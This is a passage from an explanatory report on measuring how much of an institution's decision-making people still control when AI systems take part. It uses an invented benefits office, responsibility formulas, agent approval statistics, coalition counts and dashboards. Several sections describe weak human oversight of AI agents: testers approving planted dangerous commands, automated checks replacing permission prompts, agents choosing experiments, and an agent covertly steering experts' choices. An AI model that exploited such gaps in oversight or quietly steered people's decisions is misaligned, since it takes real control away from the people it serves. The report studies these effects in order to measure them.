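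Finally, the model assumes that people and machines behave consistently over time. If all 120 overrides happened in the first half of the month, the share would be about 0.37 in that half and 0 in the second. The monthly records would still give 0.22, which describes neither half. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the result stabilizes, and recommend testing how much it changes under different assumptions.

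### Judging a single past decision

An average over thousands of claims is of little use to someone investigating one of them. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) keep the original formula for repeated past decisions and add two measures for a single event.

The first new measure is the person's share of the information behind the decision. In the researchers' worked example, a warning system signals a type of problem that occurs in 20% of cases. Given the system's accuracy, the warning alone would make the probability of a problem 72%. The operator has seen strong evidence that nothing is wrong, which alone would make the probability 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. By their distance measure, 8% is almost four times as far from the system's 72% as from the operator's 1%, so the operator's share of the information is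 79%.

The second new measure is how reasonable the person's action was, judged by its expected value rather than by how it turned out. The operator lost 20 points by ignoring the warning, because there was a problem. But with an 8% chance of a problem, ignoring the warning had an expected value of 7.6 points, compared with −8.4 for acting on it. Ignoring it therefore scores 1, the maximum, and acting on it scores almost 0.

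The reasonableness score has a technical weakness, because it depends on the units used to measure value. The score is e raised to the power of the chosen action's value minus the best action's value. Here, acting on the warning is worth 16 points less than the best action, so its score is close to zero. If the investigator counted in thousands of points, the gap would be 0.016 and the same action would score 0.98. Investigators would have to agree on a scale before they looked at the case.

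Both measures also require probabilities that an ordinary case file doesn't contain. To apply them to a refused claim, an investigator would have to estimate how strongly the payslips alone supported refusal and how much the caseworker should have trusted the software.

### Pivotal choices

An older approach measures how close a person's choice came to deciding the outcome. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) give anyone whose choice was a cause of the outcome a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's choice would decide it.

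In a 3–0 vote under majority rule, no single voter could have changed the result. But if one had voted the other way, each of the remaining two would have been decisive, so N is 1 and each voter scores 1/2. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch before any one voter became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, everyone on the winning side scores 1.

The three voters' scores add up to 1.5, so they are not shares. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) stresses that the scores don't behave like probabilities. But Chockler (2016) says in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that they broadly match how people allocate responsibility.

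The caseworkers in the invented office make the final decision, so they could have changed the outcome of any of their 4,000 claims by choosing differently. Their pivotality score is 1 for every claim, including those they accepted unread. The software also scores 1 for any claim where a different recommendation would have changed the caseworker's decision. Pivotality is therefore nearly useless for detecting rubber-stamping by someone free to override the recommendation.

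The score is more informative about how an institution combines its decision-makers' judgments. Suppose the office refused a claim if either the software or the caseworker objected. When both objected, each would score 1/2, because the other's objection would have to be removed before its own could affect the outcome. If a refusal required both objections, each would score 1. A manager could use these scores to find steps where one error, human or automated, is enough to harm a claimant.

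Douer and Meyer object that the formula applies to one known set of past choices, whereas a designer needs an average over uncertain future cases. Chockler and Halpern address a different kind of uncertainty, about what the person knew, by defining blame as the responsibility a person could have expected to have before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows who. The one with the bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, which a moral judgment would need to consider.

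### Shapley values

Shapley values, from game theory, divide all of a joint result among its contributors. The method adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the result. Suppose tossing a coin would give the right outcome in 50% of claims, the software alone in 90%, caseworkers alone in 80%, and the two together in 94%. If the software comes first, it adds 40 percentage points and the caseworkers add 4. If the caseworkers come first, they add 30 and the software adds 14. The averages are 27 points for the software and 17 for the caseworkers, so the caseworkers' share of the improvement is 17/44, or 39%. If either alone would have been right every time, each would get a half share.

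In the 3–0 vote, each voter would get 1/3 rather than 1/2, so the shares would add up to 1. To use this method, someone must find out how the person and the machine would each have performed alone. An office could learn how caseworkers do without the software by hiding its recommendations, but it would still need a reliable way to determine which outcomes were right.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that Shapley values tend to give more blame to whoever contributes more, which may not match people's sense of responsibility. They propose rules for systems that pass uncertain cases to a person. If the AI decides a case alone and gets it wrong, the AI and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on are responsible, even if a person would have made the same mistake, because in their view the AI should always consider whether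 to ask for help. If the AI passes the case on and a person working alone would also have got it wrong, the person is responsible. These rules assign blame according to what each party ought to do, so they don't measure who influenced the outcome.

### Which question each formula answers

*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which is about AI-assisted research in information theory, argues against splitting credit between people and AI by percentage, because a percentage has no stable meaning unless the people who calculate it specify what it measures, and because one contribution may depend on another. The paper recommends describing what each did instead. An institution that still wants a number should at least decide first what it will measure.

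The choice of formula matters a lot, as two other papers show. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) reverses the logic of ResQu. It divides the information that a person's input shares with the finished text by all the information in the text. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses "empowerment", which measures how much a person's actions could influence what happens next, regardless of what the person is likely to do.

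The table applies the formulas to a caseworker who reads every file, independently reaches the same answer as the software and is free to override it. In this example, the caseworker and the software are always right and have equally strong evidence.

| Formula | Question it answers | Her score |
|---|---|---:|
| ResQu | How much of the outcome does the machine's output leave open? | 0 |
| ResQu reversed | How much of the outcome could one predict from her own judgment? | 1 |
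| Information share in one case | How much of the evidence came from her? | 0.5 |
| Pivotality | How close was her choice to deciding the outcome? | 1 |
| Shapley value | How much did she add on average, with and without the machine? | 0.5 |
| Empowerment | How much could she have influenced the outcome? | The maximum |

For the invented office, ResQu is probably the most practical of these to calculate every month, because it requires only the recommendations and final outcomes. A fall from 0.22 to 0.05 would mean that the software's recommendations had become much better predictors of caseworkers' decisions. As with a fall in the override rate, managers would still need to find out why.

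## Counting decisions made with AI agents and chat assistants

In the invented benefits office, the software makes one recommendation for each claim it passes to a caseworker, and the office records each recommendation. Some newer uses of AI don't fit this pattern. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps after a single instruction, and it's unclear how many of those steps are decisions. A manager may also privately ask a chatbot how to handle a difficult claim, and the office's log will show only that she decided it.

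An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. This definition comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models. The definition covers both agents that ask permission before every step and agents that work alone overnight.

### What to count when an agent does the work

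Suppose a caseworker at the invented office tells an agent to process 40 claims that lack payslips. She writes the plan herself. The agent should get the payslips from employers, work out each claimant's income and apply the office's rules, but check with her before refusing anyone. It takes 200 actions, five for each claim. It asks for her approval before each of its ten refusals, and she agrees every time. It grants the other 30 claims without asking.

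| Unit | Total | Made or approved by a person | Human share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Action | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Approval request | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Plan | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Finished task | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Outcome for a claimant | 40 | 10 | 25% |

The 25% figure belongs in the office's monthly share of decisions signed by a person, because its other figures also count outcomes for claimants.

Counting actions makes the human share depend on how many actions the agent takes. If a new version of the agent did the same job in 100 actions, the share would double to 10%, even though the caseworker did nothing differently. But actions are the right unit for security, since one action out of 200 may delete a file or send a claimant's bank details to the wrong address.

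The 100% for approval requests means only that the caseworker answered every request the agent made, and it leaves out the 30 claims the agent never asked about. Approval requests are more useful for testing attention, because an auditor can plant a wrong one and see whether the caseworker refuses it.

Plans show who decided the overall approach. In this example, the caseworker's rule about refusals probably mattered more than any of her ten approvals. If the agent had written the plan and she had accepted it unread, the office could still report 100%. The office should therefore record who wrote each plan and what the other party changed.

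Counting finished tasks is a poor way to measure who decided, because a person requested nearly all of them, even if the request was only "deal with the backlog". But the size of the tasks can show how much people delegate at a time. If the average task grows from handling one claim to handling 40, people are giving far fewer instructions for the same amount of work.

### How often people approve, refuse and interrupt

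The best data on these units come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. At the time of Anthropic's study, users had to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched off all manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each step in advance to intervening when something goes wrong. In the terms used for weapons, they move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

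That is plausible, but a 9% interruption rate doesn't show whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns. Interruptions also aren't equivalent to overrides. Only 32% of them supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built. A person appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of them. The figure was 87% for actions on the simplest tasks and 67% for those on highly complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. These figures are based on a model's judgments about single actions, and Anthropic can't see any later review in a customer's own systems. An agent that takes 1,000 steps also has as much weight in the sample as 100 agents that take ten each, so the 73% is not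 a share of tasks or decisions.

Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person could, in principle, check all of those. But nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and an office that writes to the public would have a much higher proportion of irreversible actions. If the invented agent sent a letter about each of its 40 claims, at least 20% of its actions would be hard to reverse.

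According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of its plans. An auditor who looked only at permission requests might think these users were rubber-stamping, while one who looked only at plans would probably think they were careful.

The invented caseworker's ten approvals out of ten are also unremarkable at an approval rate of 97%. If each request had a 97% chance of approval, independently of the others, someone would approve ten in a row about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). Most requests are probably for safe, routine actions, so users may be right to approve nearly all of them.

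To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that it was a coding study. In each session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage than ordinary users would. Even so, the decline within sessions is a good reason to plant errors both early and late in a caseworker's day.

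Anthropic used these results to argue for "auto mode", in which an automated check replaces most permission requests. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans, and in October the company announced it would extend the default to most Claude apps.

Approval figures from before and after such a change are hard to compare. Suppose the invented office installs a similar check, so the agent asks the caseworker about only two of the ten refusals. She still answers 100% of its requests, but the share of outcomes she signs falls from 25% to 5%.

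The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a design decision by its developers rather than an inevitable result of its capability. For example, a new default setting changes who approves an action even if the model stays the same. An institution should publish these settings alongside its approval rates, as with the risk filters in German tax offices.

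### Who chooses the goal and who chooses the method

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The model classified each decision as planning, such as what to build and what counts as finished, or execution, such as which files to change. It then attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

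Combining these two percentages into a single human share requires knowing how many decisions of each kind there were. In a session with ten planning and ten execution decisions, the user would make nine of the 20, or 45%. With ten planning and 90 execution decisions, she would make 25 of the 100, or 25%. The share also depends on how finely the model divides the work, as it did when counting Herbert Simon's premises.

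The study gives another reason not to count actions. An instruction led to about five actions when the model rated the person giving it a novice at the task, and about 12 when it rated them an expert. The model based its ratings partly on how precisely people gave directions and what they asked Claude to verify. Measuring involvement by share of actions would therefore make the people who seemed to direct the agent best look the least involved.

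The method would suit an institution that wants to know what its staff still decide when they work with agents. A benefits office could have a model list the decisions in a sample of sessions and ask two trained raters to check the list. But the study covers only interactive sessions, and Anthropic acknowledges that a substantial share of use is not interactive. People probably make a smaller proportion of decisions when an agent runs without them.

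### Human involvement in AI research

AI companies increasingly use agents to develop AI. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues report that some observers expect this to lead to fully automated research that people would find harder to understand and control, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Measuring which decisions researchers still make could help settle this disagreement.

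In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It also found that some parts of the work were becoming automated but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that, according to the company, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

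The phrase "steer or contribute" can cover very different amounts of work. Someone might steer by correcting an agent every few minutes or by typing one sentence, and might contribute most of the code or a single line. Suppose that, out of 100 changes, people wrote most of the code for 20, guided an agent closely on 30 and gave a one-line instruction for 38. The human share would be 20%, 50% or 88%, depending on how much involvement counts.

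The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generates three-quarters of new code across Google and that developers then review it. Both this figure and the earlier Google one can be true, despite seeming to conflict, because an engineer can steer a change without writing any of it. People's share of Google's new code is 25% if counted by authorship and could be as high as 100% if counted by review.

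Code changes may also be the wrong decisions to count. According to *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026), DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu has said that agents now control part of the lab's computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. The lab has not said how large that part is. One choice of experiment can determine the purpose of hundreds of later code changes, but a count of code changes would not include that choice.

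In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Kavukcuoglu calls recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This is a stronger claim than DeepMind made in October, but it is about how much AI helps, not who decides. Output figures don't measure who decides either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If each engineer made as many decisions as before, the number of human decisions per line of code would fall to an eighth without anyone losing the final say.

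A better measure for a laboratory might be the share of its computing power that it uses for experiments a person chose. This would give a large training run more weight than a small test, and the laboratory should already have most of the data. It could also publish how often researchers reject experiments that agents propose, although a low rejection rate would be as hard to interpret as a low override rate.

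### Chat assistants behind a signed decision

When someone uses a chat assistant, a person makes the final decision, but the office may have no record of the advice. Suppose a manager at the invented office has to settle a complaint from a claimant who lost her home after a late payment. The manager pastes the correspondence into a chatbot, which summarises it and suggests three responses. The manager picks one and signs a letter the chatbot drafted. The log names the manager as the actor and shows no recommendation, so AI appears to have had less influence on this case than on one in which a caseworker approved a recommendation from the office's own software.

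benjosaur, a blogger who builds AI tools for government, argues in *Does the human still make the decision?* that help from AI takes part of the final decision away from people, even when the help is accurate. The main example is a public consultation in which AI sorts the responses by theme. Choosing the most important theme in a response requires judgment and loses information. The themes then shape how officials describe the responses, and therefore which policies seem reasonable to them. A summary has the same effect, because correct summaries of the same document can emphasise different things.

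The argument doesn't show that AI is worse than the civil servants who used to do the sorting, since they also lost information and emphasised some things over others. benjosaur accepts that a different final decision doesn't by itself prove a loss of human influence, because two groups of officials would often reach different conclusions anyway. Proof would require a change in the pattern across many decisions. An office could test for such a change by giving some randomly chosen managers the full documents instead of the AI summary.

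*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how chat assistants might weaken people's own judgment. The researchers used a privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude on whether they could lead users to form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments, or hand over decisions and actions that ought to reflect their own values. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send the assistant's words unchanged.

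Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of users giving feedback may have changed. Users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so an office is unlikely to discover the problem by asking staff whether they like their assistant.

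Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. They also don't count deference alone as disempowerment. If the invented manager let the chatbot decide, and its choice rested on accurate facts and matched her values, she would not count as disempowered, even though the chatbot made the decision. The low rate is therefore not evidence that people make most of the decisions they discuss with an assistant. The conversations also weren't a sample of officials at work, although the researchers note that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use assistants to help write speeches.

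### What an audit could recover

Prompts are the best evidence of what a chat assistant contributed, because they often show whether the person had already decided. "Write a letter refusing this claim because the income is over the limit" suggests that she had, while "Should I refuse this claim?" suggests that she hadn't. An auditor could sort prompts by whether the person requested wording, a summary, options or a decision, and report each group separately. An employer can arrange to keep prompts typed into the accounts it provides, but it usually can't see those typed into private accounts.

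Saved drafts can help when prompts are missing. If a document's history shows 600 finished words appearing at once, the author probably pasted them, though they could have come from an old letter. An auditor who has the assistant's draft can also measure how much of the final text matches it. But this only shows who chose the words. The manager might decide on a refund herself and send the chatbot's draft almost unchanged, or follow the chatbot's advice and explain it entirely in her own words.

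Interviews can fill some of the gaps, but staff may not admit to using a chatbot if the rules forbid it. A survey method called randomised response can help. Suppose a department asks 200 officials whether they used a private chatbot for a decision last month. Each secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether an individual "yes" is due to the coin or to chatbot use. If 65% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coin and the other 15 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% of officials used one. The added privacy makes the estimate less precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17% to 43%.

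The companies that run chat assistants could also provide totals without revealing individual conversations. Anthropic let three outside research groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, analyse about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 with a privacy-preserving tool. Anthropic could review their work only for accuracy, user privacy, its own confidential information and anything that could help people break its rules. A government could ask for a similar study of how often staff use their official accounts to request a recommendation about a particular person. The study would miss requests made from private accounts, because the company may not know which users are officials.

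### Britain's call for evidence on agents

Regulators are still working out what organisations should record about agents. The ICO's call for evidence, published on 8 October 2026 and open until 20 November, set out how the regulator interprets existing data protection law for agents, but created no binding rules. Rijo lists its six themes as data security, transparency, accountability, automated decision-making, fairness and purpose limitation, and lawful processing. For each theme, the ICO described the challenge and its expectations, then asked developers and users how they were dealing with it.

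The call also covers logging and who counts as the controller, the legal term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports the ICO's view that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when AI acts autonomously. Companies therefore can't blame the agent, but several companies may be involved. If the invented office's agent began to check claimants' social media posts, the office might say that the supplier had built it to do so, and the supplier might cite the office's instructions.

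A log that links each action to the instruction and settings behind it would help resolve that dispute. It would also let an auditor trace all 200 of the agent's actions to the caseworker's one request. But the controller may not be the one who made the decision. For example, the office could be the controller for all 40 of the agent's claims, even though its caseworker signed only ten of the outcomes.

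## Combining the counts into a figure for a whole institution

The invented benefits office could give a minister at least four accurate figures for the share of its decisions that people made in a single month.

| What the office counts | Decisions out of 10,000 | Share | Evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Signed by a person | 4,000 | 40% | The log |
| Genuinely reviewed by a person | About 1,400 | 14% (12% to 16%) | An audit of 400 reviews |
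| Changed by a person | 120 | 1.2% | Overrides in the log |
| Made under rules that people wrote | 10,000 | 100% | The list of rules |

The table is more informative than any one row because the gaps between rows mean different things. Caseworkers signed about 2,600 decisions without properly reviewing them, and giving them more time for each claim might reduce that number. The gap between 14% and 1.2% may need no remedy, since careful caseworkers often agree with accurate software. If the signed share fell to 20% next year but the reviewed share stayed at 14%, the office would probably have automated claims that nobody was properly reviewing. Someone who saw only the signed share would think half the human involvement had gone.

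Averaging the four rows gives 39%, which doesn't measure anything. The average would fall only to 35% if caseworkers stopped reviewing claims and accepted every recommendation.

The office should print its main counting choices next to the table. Here it counted one decision per claim, included approvals as well as refusals, and left out the 300 claims that lapsed.

### Weighting decisions by how much they matter

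By volume, people signed 40% of the office's decisions. But they signed 83% of refusals (960 of 1,160) and only 34% of approvals (3,040 of 8,840). If the office thinks refusals matter more, it can count each refusal as w approvals:

weighted share = (3,040 + 960w) ÷ (8,840 + 1,160w)

The share is 54% if w is 5 and 62% if w is 10. By choosing w, the office could report almost any share between 34% and 83%. A weight of 10 for claims that the software proposed to refuse would also raise the share genuinely reviewed from 14% to about 31%, because the software passes most of those claims to caseworkers, who review them more carefully than the proposed approvals.

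Money seems a more objective weight, but the office would have to use the amount at stake in each decision. If it used the amount paid out, every refusal would have a weight of zero. Even the amount at stake is only a rough guide to harm, since some claimants have savings and others don't. Reversibility is closer to what claimants care about, because the office can correct an underpayment next month but can't undo an eviction that followed a late payment. Someone would have to judge how reversible each kind of outcome is, though, and the office would probably overestimate how reversible its own mistakes are.

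A third option is to weight decisions by the number of people they affect. *Memetic Capture* (2026), which proposes an index of AI's influence on culture, weights decisions about what audiences see by the reach of each channel. Suppose editors choose everything on a news site with 100,000 readers, and software chooses everything in a video feed with 9.9 million viewers. The human share is 50% if the two channels count equally and 1% if they are weighted by reach.

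This weight works less well in the benefits office. Counting the manager's rule for the 6,000 automatic claims as a decision affecting 6,000 people would raise the human share from 40% to 63% (10,000 of 16,000), but it would also count those 6,000 outcomes twice, once as the manager's and once as the software's.

The office shouldn't set its own weights, because it benefits from a flattering result. A regulator or a parliamentary committee could hear from claimants, set the weights before anyone has seen the figures, and keep them fixed for several years. The unweighted figure should always appear too. It would often be simpler to publish separate shares for refusals, approvals and stopped payments and let readers decide which they care about.

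*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a metric for AI companies that avoids weights by covering only high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run or release a model. The metric, one of several in the paper, is a survey in which staff would report what AI contributed to each decision, including whether it generated the options that people chose from. In effect, this gives every other decision a weight of zero, so the survey would miss a large number of small decisions that together did serious harm.

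### When the mix of cases changes

The human share of decisions can rise even while software takes over more of every kind of work. In this invented example, an office divides its claims into simple and complex ones.

| | Simple claims | Signed by a person | Complex claims | Signed by a person | Overall share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First year, one month | 7,500 | 1,500 (20%) | 2,500 | 2,500 (100%) | 40% |
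| Second year, one month | 5,000 | 750 (15%) | 5,000 | 4,000 (80%) | 47.5% |

People signed a smaller share of both kinds of claim in the second year. The overall share rose only because more of the claims were complex, perhaps after a recession or a change in the law. To remove this effect, an analyst can apply the second year's rates to the first year's mix. That gives 15% of 7,500 plus 80% of 2,500, or 3,125 claims, so with the mix held constant, the share fell from 40% to 31%. This correction works only if the office used the same definition of "complex" in both years.

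New decisions can have the opposite effect. Suppose the office starts using software to check 5,000 existing awards a month, which nobody did before. Caseworkers still sign the same 4,000 decisions, but their share falls from 40% to 27% (4,000 of 15,000). Software also now has power over 5,000 people whose awards the office used to leave unchecked. A trend in the percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the number of decisions.

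### Decisive coalitions

The counts so far suit decisions that one person or one program completes. Boards, committees and parliaments decide by combining votes. Moon and Boudreaux address this kind of decision in their formal model of how AI erodes human agency, which borrows from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement settles the outcome, whatever everyone else wants. A minimal coalition is a decisive coalition that would stop being decisive if any member left.

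Their three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions (groups that can settle an outcome), the size of the minimal ones, and how many members of the minimal ones are people. On a hypothetical board of five people where three votes win, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If the board adds two AI members, a majority becomes four of seven and the number of minimal coalitions rises to 35.

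| Board | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | With no AI | With one AI | With two AIs | Fewest people who can win |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Five people and two AIs | 4 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Three people and two AIs | 3 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Three people | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

On the seven-member board, 30 of the 35 minimal coalitions (86%) include at least one AI, even though people hold five of the seven seats. That percentage somewhat exaggerates the AIs' power, because they need at least two people's votes to pass a proposal, and any four people can outvote them. But the percentage is calculated as if the two AIs voted independently. If both run on the same model and always vote together, a proposal needs votes from only two of the five people when the AIs support it and four when they oppose it.

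The third board shows why composition matters as well as size. When AIs replace two of the five people, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three members each, but only one consists entirely of people.

Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways for people to lose influence. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people have a part in decisions, as on the last board. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power, as on the second board. In agenda control, AI shapes which options reach the people who decide. The third board combines human disenfranchisement and AI enfranchisement.

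The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. *Graph Aggregation* (2016), a paper on voting theory, calls this arrangement oligarchic, because the winning groups are exactly that coalition and any larger group that contains it. If the coalition has only one member, *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) calls that member a dictator. The end state can arise without AI, as in a company whose founder controls all the votes. An auditor therefore needs to know who belongs to the last coalition as well as how many coalitions are left.

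#### An AI director in Kazakhstan

There is a real example of AI enfranchisement, although it is unclear how much power the AI gained. In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented an AI system called SKAI as a voting member of its board (*First in the Region*, 2025). The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), the government's account of SKAI's first board meeting, describes SKAI reporting figures on purchases from domestic producers but mentions no vote.

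Kazakh company law allows only natural persons to be directors, the lawyer Ospanov (2025) notes in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*. The fund replied to a shareholders' association that a special law lets its sole shareholder elect the board. Ospanov thinks that law says who elects directors but doesn't change who may be one. It is also unclear who would sign SKAI's ballot in a postal vote, or whether its vote would count towards a quorum.

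In May 2026, KASE's stock exchange notice *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) put the board at "eight people" but did not specify whether that included SKAI. The following counts assume that a simple majority of all members decides. If SKAI is one of the eight, it belongs to 35 of the 56 minimal coalitions (63%). If it is a ninth member, it belongs to 70 of 126 (56%). If its vote has no legal force, it belongs to none. An auditor would therefore have to establish SKAI's legal status before calculating RAND's metrics for this board. She should also find out who configures SKAI, since that person may in practice have a second vote.

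#### Thresholds and agency audits

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. The minimum would differ between areas, depending on what makes decisions legitimate and how easily people could reverse them. The invented board, with its two AI members, would already meet a rule that every winning coalition must include at least two people. If the minimum were three, the board would have to change its voting rules, for instance by also requiring a majority of the human members.

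They also recommend tracking the make-up of coalitions over many years and testing whether an organisation could go back to human decisions, which would require it to keep enough skilled people and institutional knowledge. The invented office could test this by switching its software off for a day and counting how many claims caseworkers completed correctly.

Boudreaux told RAND that the trends to watch include how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI handles one task or many. On the last point, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that AI companies keep a list of the actions their systems may take at each level of human approval, including with no approval. RAND's researchers are also developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making when institutions adopt it.

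However, coalition counts measure formal power, so they miss rubber-stamping, just as pivotality scores do. In the invented office, software is decisive for 6,000 claims and caseworkers for 4,000, so the caseworkers' share is 40%, the same as when counting signatures. Coalition counts are most useful where several members vote and where AI systems might join them.

### Agenda control

A system with no vote can sometimes choose the winner. Suppose the invented five-person board has to pick one of three plans, and everyone votes honestly.

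| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |
| One | C | A | B |

A beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. Software arranges two votes, and the winner of the first faces the remaining plan in the second. If the first vote is between A and B, C wins overall. If it is between B and C, A wins, and if it is between A and C, B wins. The software can therefore produce any of the three results by choosing the order. Yet all ten of the board's minimal coalitions still consist entirely of people.

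Shortlists are probably a more common form of agenda control. A board might receive 20 proposals but see only the three that an AI system recommends. The board's staff need to keep the other 17 so that an auditor can measure the shortlist's effect. She could ask some members to choose from the full list and others from the shortlist, then compare the results. She should also check whether the AI wrote the proposals.

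Advice during the work can have a similar effect. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports an Anthropic experiment in which 50 specialists in causal inference were asked to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. Without the participants' knowledge, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured at each of four analytical decisions and in the final recommendation. The participants followed the agent's preference on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

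Both options were defensible, so the specialists didn't necessarily make worse decisions. But the coin tosses determined most of the analysis, and a count of who decided would have attributed all of it to the specialists. Afterwards, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. This is a problem for surveys like the one proposed for high-stakes decisions at AI companies, because staff may leave out the AI's influence without realizing it.

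### Dashboards and composite indices

A few projects have tried to combine these counts into a live number or a single score. For example, MIT Media Lab's *Who Governs* dashboard tracks votes in which AI models and people choose between options. Its headline is "Human 33%, Machine 67%", but a person took part in only one of the 16 decided rounds, and human participation changed no outcomes.

The 33% appears to come from that one round. In MIT Media Lab's *Round 1*, one person voted for option D, two AI models chose option A, and A won. One of the three voters was human, which gives 33%. A third model timed out, and if it had answered, the figure would have been 25%. In MIT Media Lab's *Round 4*, the models answered the same question without a person and chose A again, and the dashboard attributed the result entirely to machines.

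| Ways to summarise the same dashboard | Human share |
|---|---:|
| Voters in the round that included a person | 33% |
| Final voting weight behind the person's option in that round | 14% |
| Rounds in which a person took part | 6% |
| Average human share over all 16 rounds | 2% |
| Outcomes that a person changed | 0% |

The 14% is lower than 33% because the voting method passed part of the person's weight on to the models and their choice. None of the five figures includes agenda control, although AI models wrote the questions and options for at least the 11 most recent rounds, according to MIT Media Lab's *Decision Round Dashboard*. The rounds are generated exercises on subjects such as spare parts and groundwater permits, so they don't measure who governs any real institution.

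Indices for businesses can treat automation as the goal. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) has a decision scale that gives 1 point to a firm where people make all recurring decisions, and 9 to a firm where software fully automates more than 55% of them and people review only exceptions. The invented office would score 9, because its software closes 60% of claims alone. It would get the same score whether its caseworkers reviewed the other 40% carefully or not at all.

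*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) compares the joint performance of people and AI with the performance of the AI alone. Its "human reliance index" is negative when the combination does worse than the AI alone. The paper warns that the index is not a proportion, but a manager who saw 0.2 on a dashboard would probably read it as 20%.

Combining several indices can also hide a decline in one behind an improvement in another. The index in *Memetic Capture* has four parts, which cover who produces culture, who selects it, how much people interact with each other, and how diverse AI-generated work is. The diversity part gets full marks if AI-generated work is at least as varied as the human baseline. An average of the four could therefore stay level while people selected less of what others see, if AI-generated work became more varied.

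### How an institution would game a target

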